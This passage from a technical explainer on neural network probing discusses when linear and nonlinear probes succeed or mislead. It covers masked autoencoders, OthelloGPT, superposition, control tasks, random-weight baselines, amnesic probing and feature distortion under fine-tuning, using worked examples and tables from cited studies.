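He and colleagues also compared their masked autoencoder with MoCo v3, which learns by giving similar vectors to altered copies of the same photograph. MoCo v3 scored higher on the linear probe, with 77.6% against 73.5%. But the masked autoencoder scored higher once they retrained one block of each network, led by 2.6 points with four blocks retrained, and reached 84.9% against 84.1% after full fine-tuning. Someone who chose between the two by linear probe would have picked the network that did worse whenever some or all of its blocks were retrained.

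A similar reversal can occur without retraining any of the network. Zhu, Penachio and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models*, studied world models, which encode each video frame as a vector and predict how an action will change that vector. They compared an existing design, LeWorldModel, with a version also trained to predict where objects were. In one test environment, Push-T, a simulated pusher moves a T-shaped block. For each model, they froze the encoder, collected 50,000 vectors and trained readers to predict the block's angle. The errors below are on a scale where always guessing the average would score about 1.

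| Reader of the block's angle | LeWorldModel | Version with extra training |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.088 | 0.052 |
| Probe with one hidden layer of 256 units | 0.0052 | 0.0062 |

LeWorldModel looks much worse at representing the angle under the linear probe, but slightly better under the small nonlinear probe. With only three training runs, that slight difference may not be real, and the two models may be equal on the nonlinear measure. Either way, the extra training seems to have made the angle easier to read linearly without making it more recoverable overall.

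The version with extra training was also somewhat better at the task, succeeding in 95.2% of attempts, compared with 91.2% without it. This may be because the planner searches for actions that minimise the straight-line distance between the predicted vector and the goal's vector, and has no hidden layer to extract the angle first. The right choice of probe depends partly on what will use the representation.

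### What the from-scratch score changes

Full fine-tuning scored 84.9% on ImageNet and the linear probe scored 73.5%, but this gap is weak evidence that the probe missed information already in the pretrained encoder. A ViT-Large trained from random weights on the same labels scored 82.5%, nine points above the probe. Full fine-tuning could therefore have scored about 82.5% even if pretraining had contributed nothing, and the gap above the probe would have looked much the same.

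Pretraining raised the final score by 2.4 points and cut training from 200 passes through the labelled data to 50. The 2.4-point gain may understate how much the encoder had learned about categories during pretraining. Most of that knowledge could also be learnable from a million labels, in which case it would add little to the final score.

The 81.0% from retraining one block is also below the from-scratch score, but it is better evidence about the encoder because the 23 frozen blocks were never trained on labels. Measuring how much their pretraining contributed would also require the score of a retrained block on top of 23 randomly initialized blocks, since random features can support a fairly good classifier.

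The baseline depends on the training recipe. He and colleagues found that earlier recipes for smaller models often failed outright on ViT-Large, so they had to develop one with strong regularisation. Even with that recipe, leaving out a running average of the weights lowered accuracy by about a point.

Bisulco, Balestriero and colleagues (2025) found a very different baseline in *From Linearity to Non-Linearity*, where they pretrained small masked autoencoders on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories. Their best model reached about 95.6% accuracy after full fine-tuning, while training from scratch on the labels alone levelled off at 83–84%. Retraining only the last block came within 2% of full fine-tuning, roughly ten points above training from scratch. So with this architecture and recipe, the labels alone can't account for what the last block recovered. The difference from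 ImageNet probably has a lot to do with the number of labels, since CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training pictures.

Bisulco and colleagues also disagree with the earlier claim by Kaiming He and colleagues that linear probe and fine-tuning scores are largely uncorrelated. In the Bisulco experiments on CIFAR-10, changing the autoencoder's design moved both scores in nearly the same way, although the differences between designs were smaller after fine-tuning. Masked autoencoders therefore don't always show a mismatch between the two scores, so it has to be checked for in each case.

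### The wrong name for the variable

A linear probe can also fail because the researcher's labels describe the variable in a different form from the one in the network. The standard example is OthelloGPT, a transformer trained to predict legal next moves in the board game Othello from the sequence of earlier moves, without ever receiving a picture of the board.

"Emergent World Representations" (Li et al., 2022) studied Othello-GPT, a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. It used probes to read the state of each square from the network's activations, with the labels "empty", "black" and "white". Linear probes failed, but probes with a hidden layer worked. Editing the activations to change the board that the nonlinear probe read also changed the network's predicted moves. So the network was using a representation of the board, and it seemed to be nonlinear. In 2023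 Neel Nanda showed that linear probes work if the labels are "empty", "mine" and "theirs", where "mine" means belonging to the player about to move.

The reason is easy to see in symbols. For an occupied square, let *m* be +1 if the piece belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let *t* be +1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. If we write *c* = +1 for a black piece and *c* = −1 for a white one, then

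*c* = *mt*

Colour is the product of *m* and *t*, like *z* = *h*₁*h*₂ in the worked example. A linear probe for colour can therefore fail almost completely even when the network represents both *m* and *t* linearly. The probe needs the direction for *m* when black is about to move and the opposite direction when white is. In training data that mix the two cases, these directions cancel. A probe with a hidden layer can multiply *m* by *t*, so it works with either set of labels.

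"Mine" and "theirs" also suit the network's task better. A move in Othello is legal if it traps a line of the opponent's pieces. This rule is the same for both players, so a network that represents ownership needs to learn it only once.

Poulis and colleagues' early-layer truth probes, which ranked negated statements backwards, may show the same pattern. Those layers may have represented word association and, separately, whether the statement contains a "not", but not yet the product of the two. A linear probe trained at one of those layers on plain and negated statements together might then score low, leading someone to conclude that the layer had no information about truth, even though it represented both factors linearly.

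A low linear score thus applies to only one labelling of the variable. Ruling out a better one is hard, because nobody can try every relabelling and the right one may be obvious only in hindsight.

### More features than dimensions

Even if the researcher is looking for the right variable and it has its own direction in the activations, other variables can prevent a linear probe from reading it accurately. Suppose a network represents three features, A, B and C, in a vector of only two numbers. When present, A adds (1, 0) to the vector, B adds (0, 1) and C adds (0.6, 0.6). No input has all three features.

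| Features present | Vector | Sum of the two numbers | Is C present? |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0) | 0 | no |
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | no |
| B | (0, 1) | 1 | no |
| C | (0.6, 0.6) | 1.2 | yes |
| A and C | (1.6, 0.6) | 2.2 | yes |
| B and C | (0.6, 1.6) | 2.2 | yes |
| A and B | (1, 1) | 2 | no |

All seven vectors are different, so the vector determines whether C is present. But (1, 1) lies inside the triangle formed by the three vectors that include C, and no straight line can put the three corners of a triangle on one side and a point inside it on the other. Every linear probe for C therefore makes at least one mistake.

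Now suppose that A and B never occur together in the training data. A probe that answers "C" whenever the sum exceeds 1.1 is correct on the six remaining cases, and on any held-out inputs of the same kinds. But when A and B do occur together, the sum is 2 and the probe wrongly detects C.

Researchers call the representation of more features than there are dimensions superposition. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, use it to separate two claims that people often treat as one. Linear representation means that the activation vector is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by that feature's value. Linear accessibility means that a linear probe can recover each value from the sum. In the example, C is linearly represented but not linearly accessible. If *a*ⱼ is the direction of feature *j* and *z*ⱼ its value, a probe with weights *b* outputs

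*b*·*h* = Σⱼ *z*ⱼ(*b*·*a*ⱼ)

The term for the target feature is the signal, and all the other terms are interference.

How serious this is depends on the number of dimensions *d*, the number of features *m* and the number *k* that are active in any one input. Two random directions in *d* dimensions overlap by roughly 1/√*d*. In the worst case, the overlaps of all *k* active features have the same sign and add up, so each must be smaller than ε/*k* to keep the total error below ε. This requires a number of dimensions proportional to *k*² log *m*. Garg and colleagues prove that no arrangement of directions does much better if linear probes have to work for every feature and every combination of active features. Older results from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering signals with few nonzero entries from few measurements, show that about *k* log(*m*/*k*) dimensions are enough if the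 decoder can be nonlinear.

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares linear and nonlinear recovery in an example with a million features, 100 of them active at once. Nonlinear recovery needs about 920 dimensions and linear recovery about 20,000, while a typical language model has 4,096. These figures come from setting the unknown constants in the formulas to one, so they show how the requirements scale and are not estimates for a real model.

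For typical inputs, the outlook for linear probes is much better. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, considers random directions and a fixed set of active features. The overlaps then have random signs and largely cancel, so the interference grows with √*k* instead of *k*, and a number of dimensions proportional to *k* log *m* is enough. For any single feature, the probability that interference exceeds ε is at most

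2 exp(−*d*ε²/2*k*)

With 4,096 dimensions, 100 active features and an allowed error of 0.5, the bound is about 1.2%. Random crowding should therefore rarely cause much error in a single probe for one variable. The bound doesn't cover features whose directions overlap heavily, as C's does with A's and B's, or inputs chosen because their features interfere.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested new combinations of features on synthetic data. They generated sparse lists of feature values, compressed them into fewer dimensions with a linear map, and trained readers to tell whether the first feature's value exceeded 0.5. Certain combinations of features appeared only in the test. With up to 500 features, a linear probe was right about 83% of the time on these combinations, and sparse coding reached 92%. Sparse coding learns a set of directions, then searches separately for each vector to find a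 few directions that add up to it. The same search reached about 97% when they gave it the true directions, even with 10,000 features, so the compressed vectors still contained the information. With thousands of features, however, sparse coding could no longer learn the directions well, and it did worse than the linear probe.

On real language models, the advantage almost disappears. Across eight text classification datasets, classifiers on sparse codes from Gemma-2-2B averaged 95.8%, and linear probes on the raw activations averaged 95.6%. For the much smaller Pythia-70M, the averages were 92.4% and 92.2%. But these tests used ordinary held-out text, and Barin-Pacela and colleagues point out that no public natural-language benchmark withholds combinations of concepts. There is good evidence, then, that superposition hurts linear probes little on familiar kinds of text, but hardly any evidence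 yet about how much it hurts them on unfamiliar combinations in real models.

### Do the network's own layers read linearly?

Defenders of linear probes can reply that a variable that is not linearly accessible may be of little use to the network either. Elhage and colleagues made a similar argument in 2022, which Garg and colleagues quote. A typical layer applies a linear function and then a nonlinearity, so a neuron in the next layer can respond in a single step to a linearly represented feature, but not to a nonlinearly represented one.

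Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, develop this into a theorem about two parts of a transformer that are purely linear. One is the path in an attention head that determines what the head copies from one position to another. The other is the unembedding matrix, which turns the final vector into a score for every possible next token. Let *W* be the matrix of either part, and suppose that some fixed weighting φ of its outputs gives the value of a feature in every context. That value is then

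φᵀ*Wh* = *w*·*h*, where *w* = *W*ᵀφ

and *w* is the same for every input. Everything that this part of the network picks up about the feature lies along one direction, and a linear probe with weights *w* would pick it up too.

The theorem is correct, but it applies only to features that a linear map can already decode, so we can't use it to determine whether truth, or any other variable, is one of them. It does support the inference that if no linear probe can read a variable at some layer, then no attention head is copying it from that layer in directly usable form. If that layer is the last one, the unembedding isn't reading the variable either.

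Saurez and colleagues also trained a two-layer transformer to divide whole numbers modulo 97, replacing the usual linear unembedding with a small nonlinear network. The model was right about 95% of the time, but a linear probe on the same activations was right only about 20% of the time, compared with about 1% for guessing. In some training runs, the model arranged the numbers in a circle, and the linear probe succeeded too.

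This is an unusually clean case of a linear probe missing something. The network's own output supplies the answer, so there was no fine-tuning that could have taught it. The experiment also supports the architectural argument, because the linear arrangement became optional once the output no longer required it.

In an ordinary language model, however, only the last layer is read purely linearly, apart from a rescaling. Every earlier layer also feeds nonlinear computations. Feedforward layers apply a nonlinearity to their linear readings and then combine the results. Attention heads compute where to attend by multiplying a linear reading at one position by a linear reading at another. Saurez and colleagues note that features that work through this kind of gating may fall outside their theorem.

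Each of the two hidden units that compute the product *h*₁*h*₂ receives only a weighted sum of *h*₁ and *h*₂, which contains no linearly usable information about the product, but the product is available to the next layer. A linear probe thus corresponds to what a single neuron receives before its nonlinearity, while a probe with one hidden layer corresponds to what a whole feedforward layer can compute. Garg and colleagues' results are consistent with this. They show that adding a nonlinearity to the output of each linear probe hardly increases the number of features the probes can access, so the gain comes from combining several units.

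Vompa suggests that several layers in sequence could recover features that are superposed too densely for any linear probe to read, because transformers can implement the iterative algorithms that do this. This result is about what transformers can compute, and it is still unclear whether trained language models do anything similar.

Unlike a nonlinear probe, a feedforward layer in a trained network doesn't get its weights from the researcher's labels. The probe's success therefore shows that some feedforward layer could compute the variable at that point, but not that the network's next layer does. The simplest check is to run a linear probe on later layers, where the variable should appear in linear form if the network has computed it for later linear use. If it didn't appear in that form at any layer, that would be better evidence against such a use than a low score at one layer. But it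 still wouldn't show that the network lacks the information. OthelloGPT, for example, doesn't need to compute a piece's colour, because ownership is enough to find the legal moves.

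## Does a high probe score show that the network represents the variable?

A linear probe can score well on a variable that the network never learned. The probe may have memorised its training data, or the variable may be so easy to compute that even a network with random weights makes it linearly readable. Even if the network did learn the variable, the variable may have no effect on the network's output. A linear probe can also miss a variable that the network represents.

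### How many labels can a probe memorise?

In 1965, the information theorist Thomas Cover counted how many ways of labelling a set of points a linear classifier can reproduce without error. With *N* points and two possible labels, there are 2ᴺ labellings. Häberle and Bölcskei (2026), in *Separation Capacity of Scattering Networks*, give the number that a classifier without a constant can reproduce in *n* dimensions:

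*L*(*N*, *n*) = 2 Σ (*N* − 1 choose *k*), with *k* running from 0 to *n* − 1

The formula holds for points in general position, meaning that any *n* or fewer of the vectors are linearly independent. Adding a constant *b* to a probe is equivalent to adding a dimension in which every point has the value 1, so a probe with a constant on *d*-dimensional vectors has *n* = *d* + 1.

The proof, which *Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) outlines, adds the points one at a time. Take any labelling of the first *N* points that the classifier can reproduce. If some boundary that produces it passes exactly through the new point, a slight tilt puts the new point on either side, so it can take either label. If no such boundary exists, its label is fixed. Forcing the boundary through a point uses up one dimension, so *L*(*N*, *n* − 1) labellings leave the new point free, and

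*L*(*N* + 1, *n*) = *L*(*N*, *n*) + *L*(*N*, *n* − 1)

The four points in the earlier worked example lie in a plane, so *n* is 3 and the formula gives 14 of the 16 labellings. The other two are the product *h*₁*h*₂ and its opposite.

When *N* is no larger than *n*, the formula gives 2ᴺ, which is every possible labelling. A probe with a constant term, trained on vectors of 4,096 numbers, can therefore fit any labelling of up to 4,097 points in general position. With 2,000 statements, it can reach 100% training accuracy on any of the 2²⁰⁰⁰ possible labellings, nearly all of which are unrelated to whether the statements are true.

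Above 4,097 points, the share of labellings that the probe can fit stays close to 100% at first, then falls sharply. It is about 98% at 8,000 points, exactly 50% at 8,194 and about 1% at 8,400. A perfect fit to 20,000 statements would therefore be good evidence of a real pattern. The probe can fit fewer labellings if the vectors aren't in general position, for example because they all lie in a smaller subspace. Compressing the vectors to 16 numbers, as Mehri and Schütze do, lowers the number of points at which the probe can fit half the labellings to 34.

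Memorising random labels doesn't help with new inputs, so Cover's argument undermines a probe's training score but not, by itself, its held-out score. Memorisation can still raise the held-out score when the test inputs repeat something from the training inputs. Such repetition is bound to happen when a probe classifies individual words, because the same words recur.

### Control tasks and shuffled targets

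Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how accurate this kind of memorisation can make a probe. They probed ELMo, a 2018 language model, for the part of speech of each word in a collection of English sentences, with 45 possible tags. They then built a control task by giving every word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag, so that "dog" might have tag 17 wherever it appeared. A probe can succeed at the control task on new sentences only by recognising each word and remembering its tag. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

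| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Part of speech | Random tags | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear, with the vector first compressed to 10 numbers | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The hidden layer of 1,000 units adds only 0.1 points on the real task but 21.6 points on the random one. On a second task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, a probe with one hidden layer did slightly better with random rules (93.0%) than with real grammar (92.3%). Smaller hidden layers made the part-of-speech probes more selective while barely reducing their accuracy. Dropout, a popular regularisation method that randomly switches off units during training, didn't reliably help.

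Low selectivity shows only that a probe could have memorised. Hewitt and Liang did find some evidence that the linear and nonlinear probes behaved differently. The nonlinear probe often labelled "Systems" in the company name "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, while the linear probe usually got such words right. They suspect that the nonlinear probe detected the plural ending and the proper noun separately and combined these clues itself.

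Layers can also compare differently on selectivity than on accuracy. A linear probe for parts of speech reached 97.2% accuracy on ELMo's first layer, 96.6% on its second, and 96.3% on an untrained layer of the same type placed on top of ELMo's trained word vectors. Selectivity was 31.4 points for the second layer, 26.0 for the first, and 20.6 for the untrained one, which suggests that the second layer learned more about parts of speech than its 0.3-point accuracy lead over the untrained layer would indicate. Hewitt and Liang explain its higher selectivity by saying that word identity is harder to read from the second layer, so a probe there has to rely more on something else that training produced. They also cite a 2018 experiment by Zhang and Bowman in which trained layers clearly beat untrained ones once the probe had fewer labels to learn from.

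Pimentel and colleagues, who favour more powerful probes, object that the control task doesn't resemble language. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text, but it has one tag throughout the control task, so the ideal way to solve the task is to memorise each word's tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether accuracy on random tags is due to the probe alone. Its prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on such tags, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although another test in the same paper had suggested the opposite. Since the vectors identify the words, the representation probably contributes to accuracy on random tags too.

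It is also unclear how to apply control tasks to properties of whole sentences, as Belinkov points out. If each sentence gets a random label and every test sentence is new, memorizing the training labels won't help the probe. For statements about cities, one could give each city a random label instead. A probe that did well on this control would need testing on cities absent from its training set.

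World-model researchers have used a simpler control, shuffling the targets. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, tested whether three types of world model, including LeWorldModel, represent the positions and velocities of simulated objects such as a pole balanced on a cart. Their probes were small nonlinear networks. They kept whole episodes out of training so that a probe couldn't succeed by remembering an almost identical neighbouring frame. They reported each probe's error as a percentage of the error of a probe trained on shuffled targets.

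In most conditions, the probe's error was 0–7% for positions and 3–22% for velocities. When a model received one frame at a time instead of three, the velocity error rose to about 130%. A single frame doesn't show how fast anything is moving, so the probe had no velocity information to use. It did worse than the control, presumably because it had fitted coincidences in its training episodes. Giving the models the true velocities reduced the error to 1–2%.

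Shuffling destroys any link between input and target, so it shows what error to expect from a representation with no information about the variable. Hewitt and Liang's control instead gives each word a fixed random tag, which preserves a link that a probe can memorise.

Neither control detects a probe that has learned a real pattern other than the intended variable. *False Sense of Security* (2025) trained probes on Google's Gemma 3 models to detect malicious requests. The probes scored 98.8–100% on held-out requests from their own datasets, but only 7.5–34.2% on HarmBench and AdvBench, two other collections of harmful requests, missing most of them. A comparison with probes trained on shuffled labels would have made the original probes look excellent, because their training data did contain a pattern that went with the label. The study suggests that this pattern was in the requests' surface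 wording, not their harmfulness.

### Can random weights do as well?

Even a probe that memorises nothing and finds the right variable may reveal little about what the network learned. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, prove that linear probes can also accurately predict a large class of variables from a sufficiently wide network with random weights.

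Suppose the representation consists of *d* features, each a random function of the input, and there are *k* latent variables to predict. Let *K* be the largest value that a feature can take before scaling. Let *R* limit how complicated each variable is as a function of the input, measured by how large the weights must be to write it as a weighted average over all possible random features. A linear readout with a mean squared error of at most ε, summed over the variables, then exists with probability at least 1 − δ if

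*d* ≥ *kK*²*R*²/(εδ)

The proof uses the fact that the variable equals a weighted average over all possible random features. A weighted average over a random sample of *d* features will therefore be close to it. The expected squared error for each variable is at most *K*²*R*²/*d*, and Markov's inequality converts this into a bound on the probability of a large error. The features are drawn at random without using the labels, which affect only the readout's weights.

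For one variable with *K* = 1 and *R* = 2, about 4,000 random features are enough to get the error below 0.01 with 90% probability. With *R* = 20, the bound rises to 400,000. The result is therefore worrying for simple properties of the input, such as an object's position in a picture, and much less so for complicated ones. It also applies to the best possible readout, not one trained on a limited number of labels. An untrained language model contains no information about where Paris is, and labels for statements about other cities don't add it. If a truth probe succeeds on new cities, and clues such as spelling can't explain why, the facts must have come from pretraining.

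To see how wide a network has to be in practice, Kutluozen and colleagues generated pairs of numbers as latent variables, passed them through 256 fixed random cosine functions, and fed the results to a small two-layer network to produce a representation. They fitted linear probes to networks with random weights and to networks trained to output the two numbers. They scored each probe by forward *R*², the share of the variables' variance that it predicts from the representation. With random weights, the score was close to 1 by a width of about 100, so from that width upwards it no longer distinguished trained networks from untrained ones.

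### Predicting the representation from the variables

Kutluozen and colleagues reserve the term "linear world model" for a representation that is little more than a linear image of the latent variables. To test for one, they reverse the direction of prediction. Let *f* be the representation and *z* the latent variables, and fit the matrix *W* and constant μ that best predict *f* from *z*. Reverse predictivity is the share of the representation's variance that they account for:

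reverse *R*² = 1 − E‖*f* − *Wz* − μ‖² / E‖*f* − E[*f*]‖²

In a vector of 100 numbers, the first two could be the latent variables and the other 98 unrelated to them, all with equal variance. A forward probe reads the first two numbers and scores 1. The reverse *R*² is 0.02, because the latent variables account for 2% of the variance.

In the simulation, this measure separated networks that the forward score could not. The results below are for a width of 1,024. Weight decay penalizes large weights during training.

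| Network | Forward *R*² | Reverse *R*² | Variance in the two leading directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, with weight decay | 1.00 | 0.99 | 99.6% |
| Trained, without weight decay | 1.00 | 0.78 | 80% |
| Random weights | about 1 | about 0.2 | 25% |

A readout needs large weights to recover a variable from a direction in which the representation hardly varies. Weight decay penalizes large weights, so training moves the latent variables into the directions with the most variance. Without weight decay, the network's outputs for the two numbers were just as accurate, but its representation kept more unrelated variation.

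A second test, spectral concentration, checks whether the latent variables lie along the representation's leading principal directions. It takes as many of these directions as there are independent latent variables, rescales them to equal variance, and measures how much of that variance the latent variables predict linearly. Both trained networks scored close to 1 at every width. Random networks scored 0.16 at width 4 but 0.71 at width 1,024, so the test separates trained from random networks less clearly when the networks are wide.

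The last test, transfer, checked whether a probe trained on latent values near the centre of their range could predict values further out. Probes on trained networks passed at every width, while probes on random networks approached their performance only at large widths.

### Pretrained vision models

Real images allow a similar comparison. Kutluozen and colleagues drew 10,000 scenes in each of two styles, underwater and western. Each scene contained four people and two animals, whose positions give 12 latent variables. Both styles used the same layout, so a probe trained on one could be tested on the other. The table compares DINOv3-B/16, a vision transformer that Meta pretrained without labels, with the same architecture with random weights.

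| Measure | Pretrained | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Forward *R*² | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| Reverse *R*² | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| Reverse *R*² as a share of its ceiling | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| Spectral concentration | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| Correlation with true positions after a change of style | 0.46 | 0.10 |

The ceiling is the share of variance in the 12 leading directions, which is the most that any linear function of 12 variables could explain. Pretraining raised the reverse score about eightfold and the forward score by less than 50%. The positions still explain less than a third of the variance they could, so the network is far from a linear world model. The other five pretrained vision transformers in the study also had higher reverse scores than their random versions. Within the DINOv3 family, larger models had better forward scores but lower reverse scores, presumably because they represent more things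 besides position.

A linear probe on the raw pixels of the scenes, shrunk to 32 × 32, reached an *R*² of 0.995, compared with the network's forward score of 0.91. These positions were already linearly readable from the pixels, so the network hadn't made them so. Forward *R*² for random weights also depended on how the researchers fitted the probe. With a fixed penalty on the probe's weights, it was 0.33 instead of 0.66, which would have made the benefit of pretraining look more than twice as large.

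Probes on DINOv3 transferred between styles better with pretrained weights than with random ones, but this test can fail. For CLIP, which OpenAI trained on captioned pictures, the correlation after a change of style was 0.34 with pretrained weights and 0.31 with random ones.

High reverse scores can mislead too. On 3D Shapes, a set of pictures of one simple object against a plain background, pretrained and random versions of DINOv3 both had a forward *R*² of 0.96, but the random version had a much higher reverse *R*² (0.67, against 0.11 for the pretrained version). The object's colour, size and position explain most of the variation in the pixels themselves (reverse *R*² is 0.84), and a random network that roughly copies its input keeps this property. On such benchmarks, which network scored higher sometimes changed when the researchers encoded the same variables differently.

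Kutluozen and colleagues therefore treat the tests as necessary conditions. A low score rules out a linear world model of the chosen variables, but a high score doesn't prove that the network has learned such a model. A low score also doesn't show that a variable is missing, because the network may encode it along a curve or in a direction with little variance.

Reverse *R*² for a single variable such as truth can't exceed the share of variance in the leading direction, and a language model also has to represent topic, grammar, style and much else. A model with a perfect truth direction could therefore still have a reverse score near zero. A more useful way to find out whether pretraining produced that direction is to compare the probe's held-out score with that of a probe trained on a network with random weights, and to test both probes on new kinds of statement.

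### Present but unused

A variable can pass all these tests even if the network doesn't use it. Belinkov describes a 2021 experiment in which he, Ravichander and Hovy trained models on data where a linguistic property had the same value in every example. The property couldn't help with the task, but a probe could learn to predict it from the models' representations.

Someone who wants to extract the variable can use the probe's predictions even if the network doesn't use the information. But the claim that the network answered "TRUE" because it represented the statement as true is causal, and testing it requires changing the representation and seeing whether the answer changes.

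Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this by deleting the information that a probe had found. For a two-way probe with a weight vector *w* of length 1, the deletion replaces each vector *h* by

*h*′ = *h* − (*w*·*h*)*w*

which removes the component along *w* and leaves the rest alone. A new probe can often find the property again in another direction, so the method trains another probe, deletes its direction too, and repeats this until a linear probe does no better than always guessing the commonest answer. The altered vectors then go back into the network.

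Elazar and colleagues measured how often BERT, whose final vectors contain 768 numbers, still predicted the right word after they deleted directions from those vectors. The input included the word, so accuracy started at 94%. Deleting any large set of directions does some damage, so they also deleted the same number of random directions for comparison.

| Property | Probe accuracy (commonest answer) | Directions deleted | Word accuracy afterwards | With random directions deleted |
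|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 12 categories | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Part of speech, 45 categories | 89.5% (13.2%) | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Names of people, places, etc. | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |

A probe detected the start of a phrase far better than guessing, but deleting that information did no harm. Deleting part-of-speech information was very damaging. Across six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from deleting the property, although six properties are too few to rule out a moderate correlation.

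The damage also matched the deleted property. In a harder version of the test, which hid the word from BERT, deleting the 12-way part of speech cut accuracy on determiners such as "the" from 82% to 17%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. Knowing the part of speech narrows the options to a handful for a determiner, but to thousands for a noun. Some of BERT's predictions changed from "and" to "rotate" and from "of" to "say".

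As a further check, Elazar and colleagues gave the deleted property back to the network as an extra input and retrained the output layer. Accuracy recovered fully when the property was part of speech (12 categories), but only to 74% when it was a word's grammatical relation to the rest of the sentence. To remove grammatical relation, the procedure had deleted 738 of the 768 directions, which evidently destroyed other information as well.

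A network's use of a variable also depends on the layer and the task. When BERT couldn't see the word, deleting phrase boundaries from the final layer lowered accuracy by 0.8–1.5 points, a little more than deleting random directions did. Deleting phrase boundaries from the middle layers had a larger effect. Part of speech was most important around layer 3 and again at layer 12, although probes could read it accurately only towards the end of the network. Choosing the layer with the best probe score, as most studies do, may therefore miss a layer where the network relies on the variable.

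If a deletion has no effect, the network may still use the property, because the method deletes only linear information. In the earlier worked example with *h*₁, *h*₂ and their product *h*₃, a linear probe can't recover the product after *h*₃ is deleted, but a later layer can by multiplying *h*₁ by *h*₂. Something similar may happen in BERT. After Elazar and colleagues deleted part of speech from one of the first seven layers, with the word visible, probes on later layers were only 6–13 points less accurate than usual. When a deletion does harm performance, some of the harm may come from removing other properties that share the same directions.

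### Changing the variable instead of deleting it

Researchers can instead push the vector towards a different value of the variable and check whether the model's behaviour changes in the specific way expected. Belinkov reports that in 2018 Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe for grammatical number to adjust a language model's activations as it processed a sentence. The adjustment had little effect on predictions in general but improved the model's choice between singular and plural verbs. They concluded that probes can find features the model uses, whereas Elazar and colleagues stress that probes often find features it doesn't use. Both can be true, since the two groups studied different properties in different models.

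In another example, editing Othello-GPT's board representation changed its moves. Marks and Tegmark shifted a language model's activations along a truth direction, which made it treat false statements as true and true ones as false. Using the direction between the average activation for true statements and the average for false ones changed the output more than using an ordinary linear probe's direction, although the two classified new statements about equally well. So a probe can be accurate without finding the direction the network is most sensitive to.

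A successful edit shows that later layers respond to the direction, which no probe score can show. It doesn't show that the direction carries only the intended variable, and a large edit may produce vectors that never occur in normal operation. Kutluozen and colleagues expect edits to become unreliable on unfamiliar inputs when the probed variable accounts for little of the representation's variance, but they haven't tested this.

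## What does full fine-tuning change, and can it score below a probe?

Full fine-tuning changes both the representation and the output layer, and it can score below a linear probe that leaves the representation unchanged. The best possible fine-tuned model is no worse than the best last-layer probe, but training follows only one path from the pretrained weights. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues showed how that path can damage a good representation in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022).

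### Feature distortion

Kumar and colleagues analysed a network with two linear layers. The first multiplies the input *x* by a matrix *B* to give the representation *Bx*. The second, the output layer, computes the prediction *v*·*Bx*. A linear probe trains only *v*, while full fine-tuning also trains *B*, usually starting *v* at random values or zero.

Suppose the prediction for a training input *x* is off by *e*. The gradient of the squared error with respect to *B* is

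2*e* *v* *x*ᵀ

and every row of this matrix is a multiple of *x*. Each training step therefore adds multiples of the training inputs to the rows of *B*. If a new input *u* is perpendicular to all the training inputs, these additions contribute nothing to *Bu*, so *u* keeps its pretrained representation however long training lasts. The output layer is different, because any change to *v* affects every input. Training fits *v* to the altered representations of the training inputs, and the network then applies it to the unaltered representation of *u*, where it no longer fits.

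A network with two input numbers and a one-number representation is enough to see this. Let

*f*(*x*) = *v*(*b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂)

with pretrained weights *b* = (1, 1), and let the correct answer be 2*x*₁ + 2*x*₂. The pretrained representation is perfect here, since doubling it gives the correct answer. Now start with *v* = 0 and train only on inputs where *x*₂ is zero. The linear probe finds *v* = 2, which is also correct for inputs where *x*₂ is not zero.

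Full fine-tuning adjusts *b* as well. Let *e* = *vb*₁ − 2 be the error at the input (1, 0). With very small steps, and up to a common positive factor, the weights change at the rates

d*v*/d*t* = −*eb*₁, d*b*₁/d*t* = −*ev*, d*b*₂/d*t* = 0

The weight *b*₂ never changes, because its input is always zero in training. Multiplying the first rate by *v* and the second by *b*₁ gives the same result, −*evb*₁, so *v*² and *b*₁² grow equally fast and *v*² − *b*₁² stays at its starting value of −1. Training ends when *vb*₁ = 2, which together with *v*² − *b*₁² = −1 gives *b*₁² = (1 + √17)/2, so *b*₁ is about 1.60 and *v* about 1.25.

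| Method | *v* | *b* | Prediction at (1, 0) | Prediction at (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | | | 2 | 2 |
| Linear probe | 2 | (1, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| Full fine-tuning from *v* = 0 | 1.25 | (1.60, 1) | 2 | 1.25 |

Fine-tuning has split the factor of two between *v* and *b*₁, and inputs along *x*₂ get only the part in *v*. Stopping early wouldn't help, because *v* rises steadily from 0 to 1.25 and the prediction at (0, 1) is never better than at the end. More training data of the same kind wouldn't help either. The linear approximation of fine-tuning, as a probe on gradient features, doesn't capture this effect because the gradient with respect to *b* is zero when *v* = 0.

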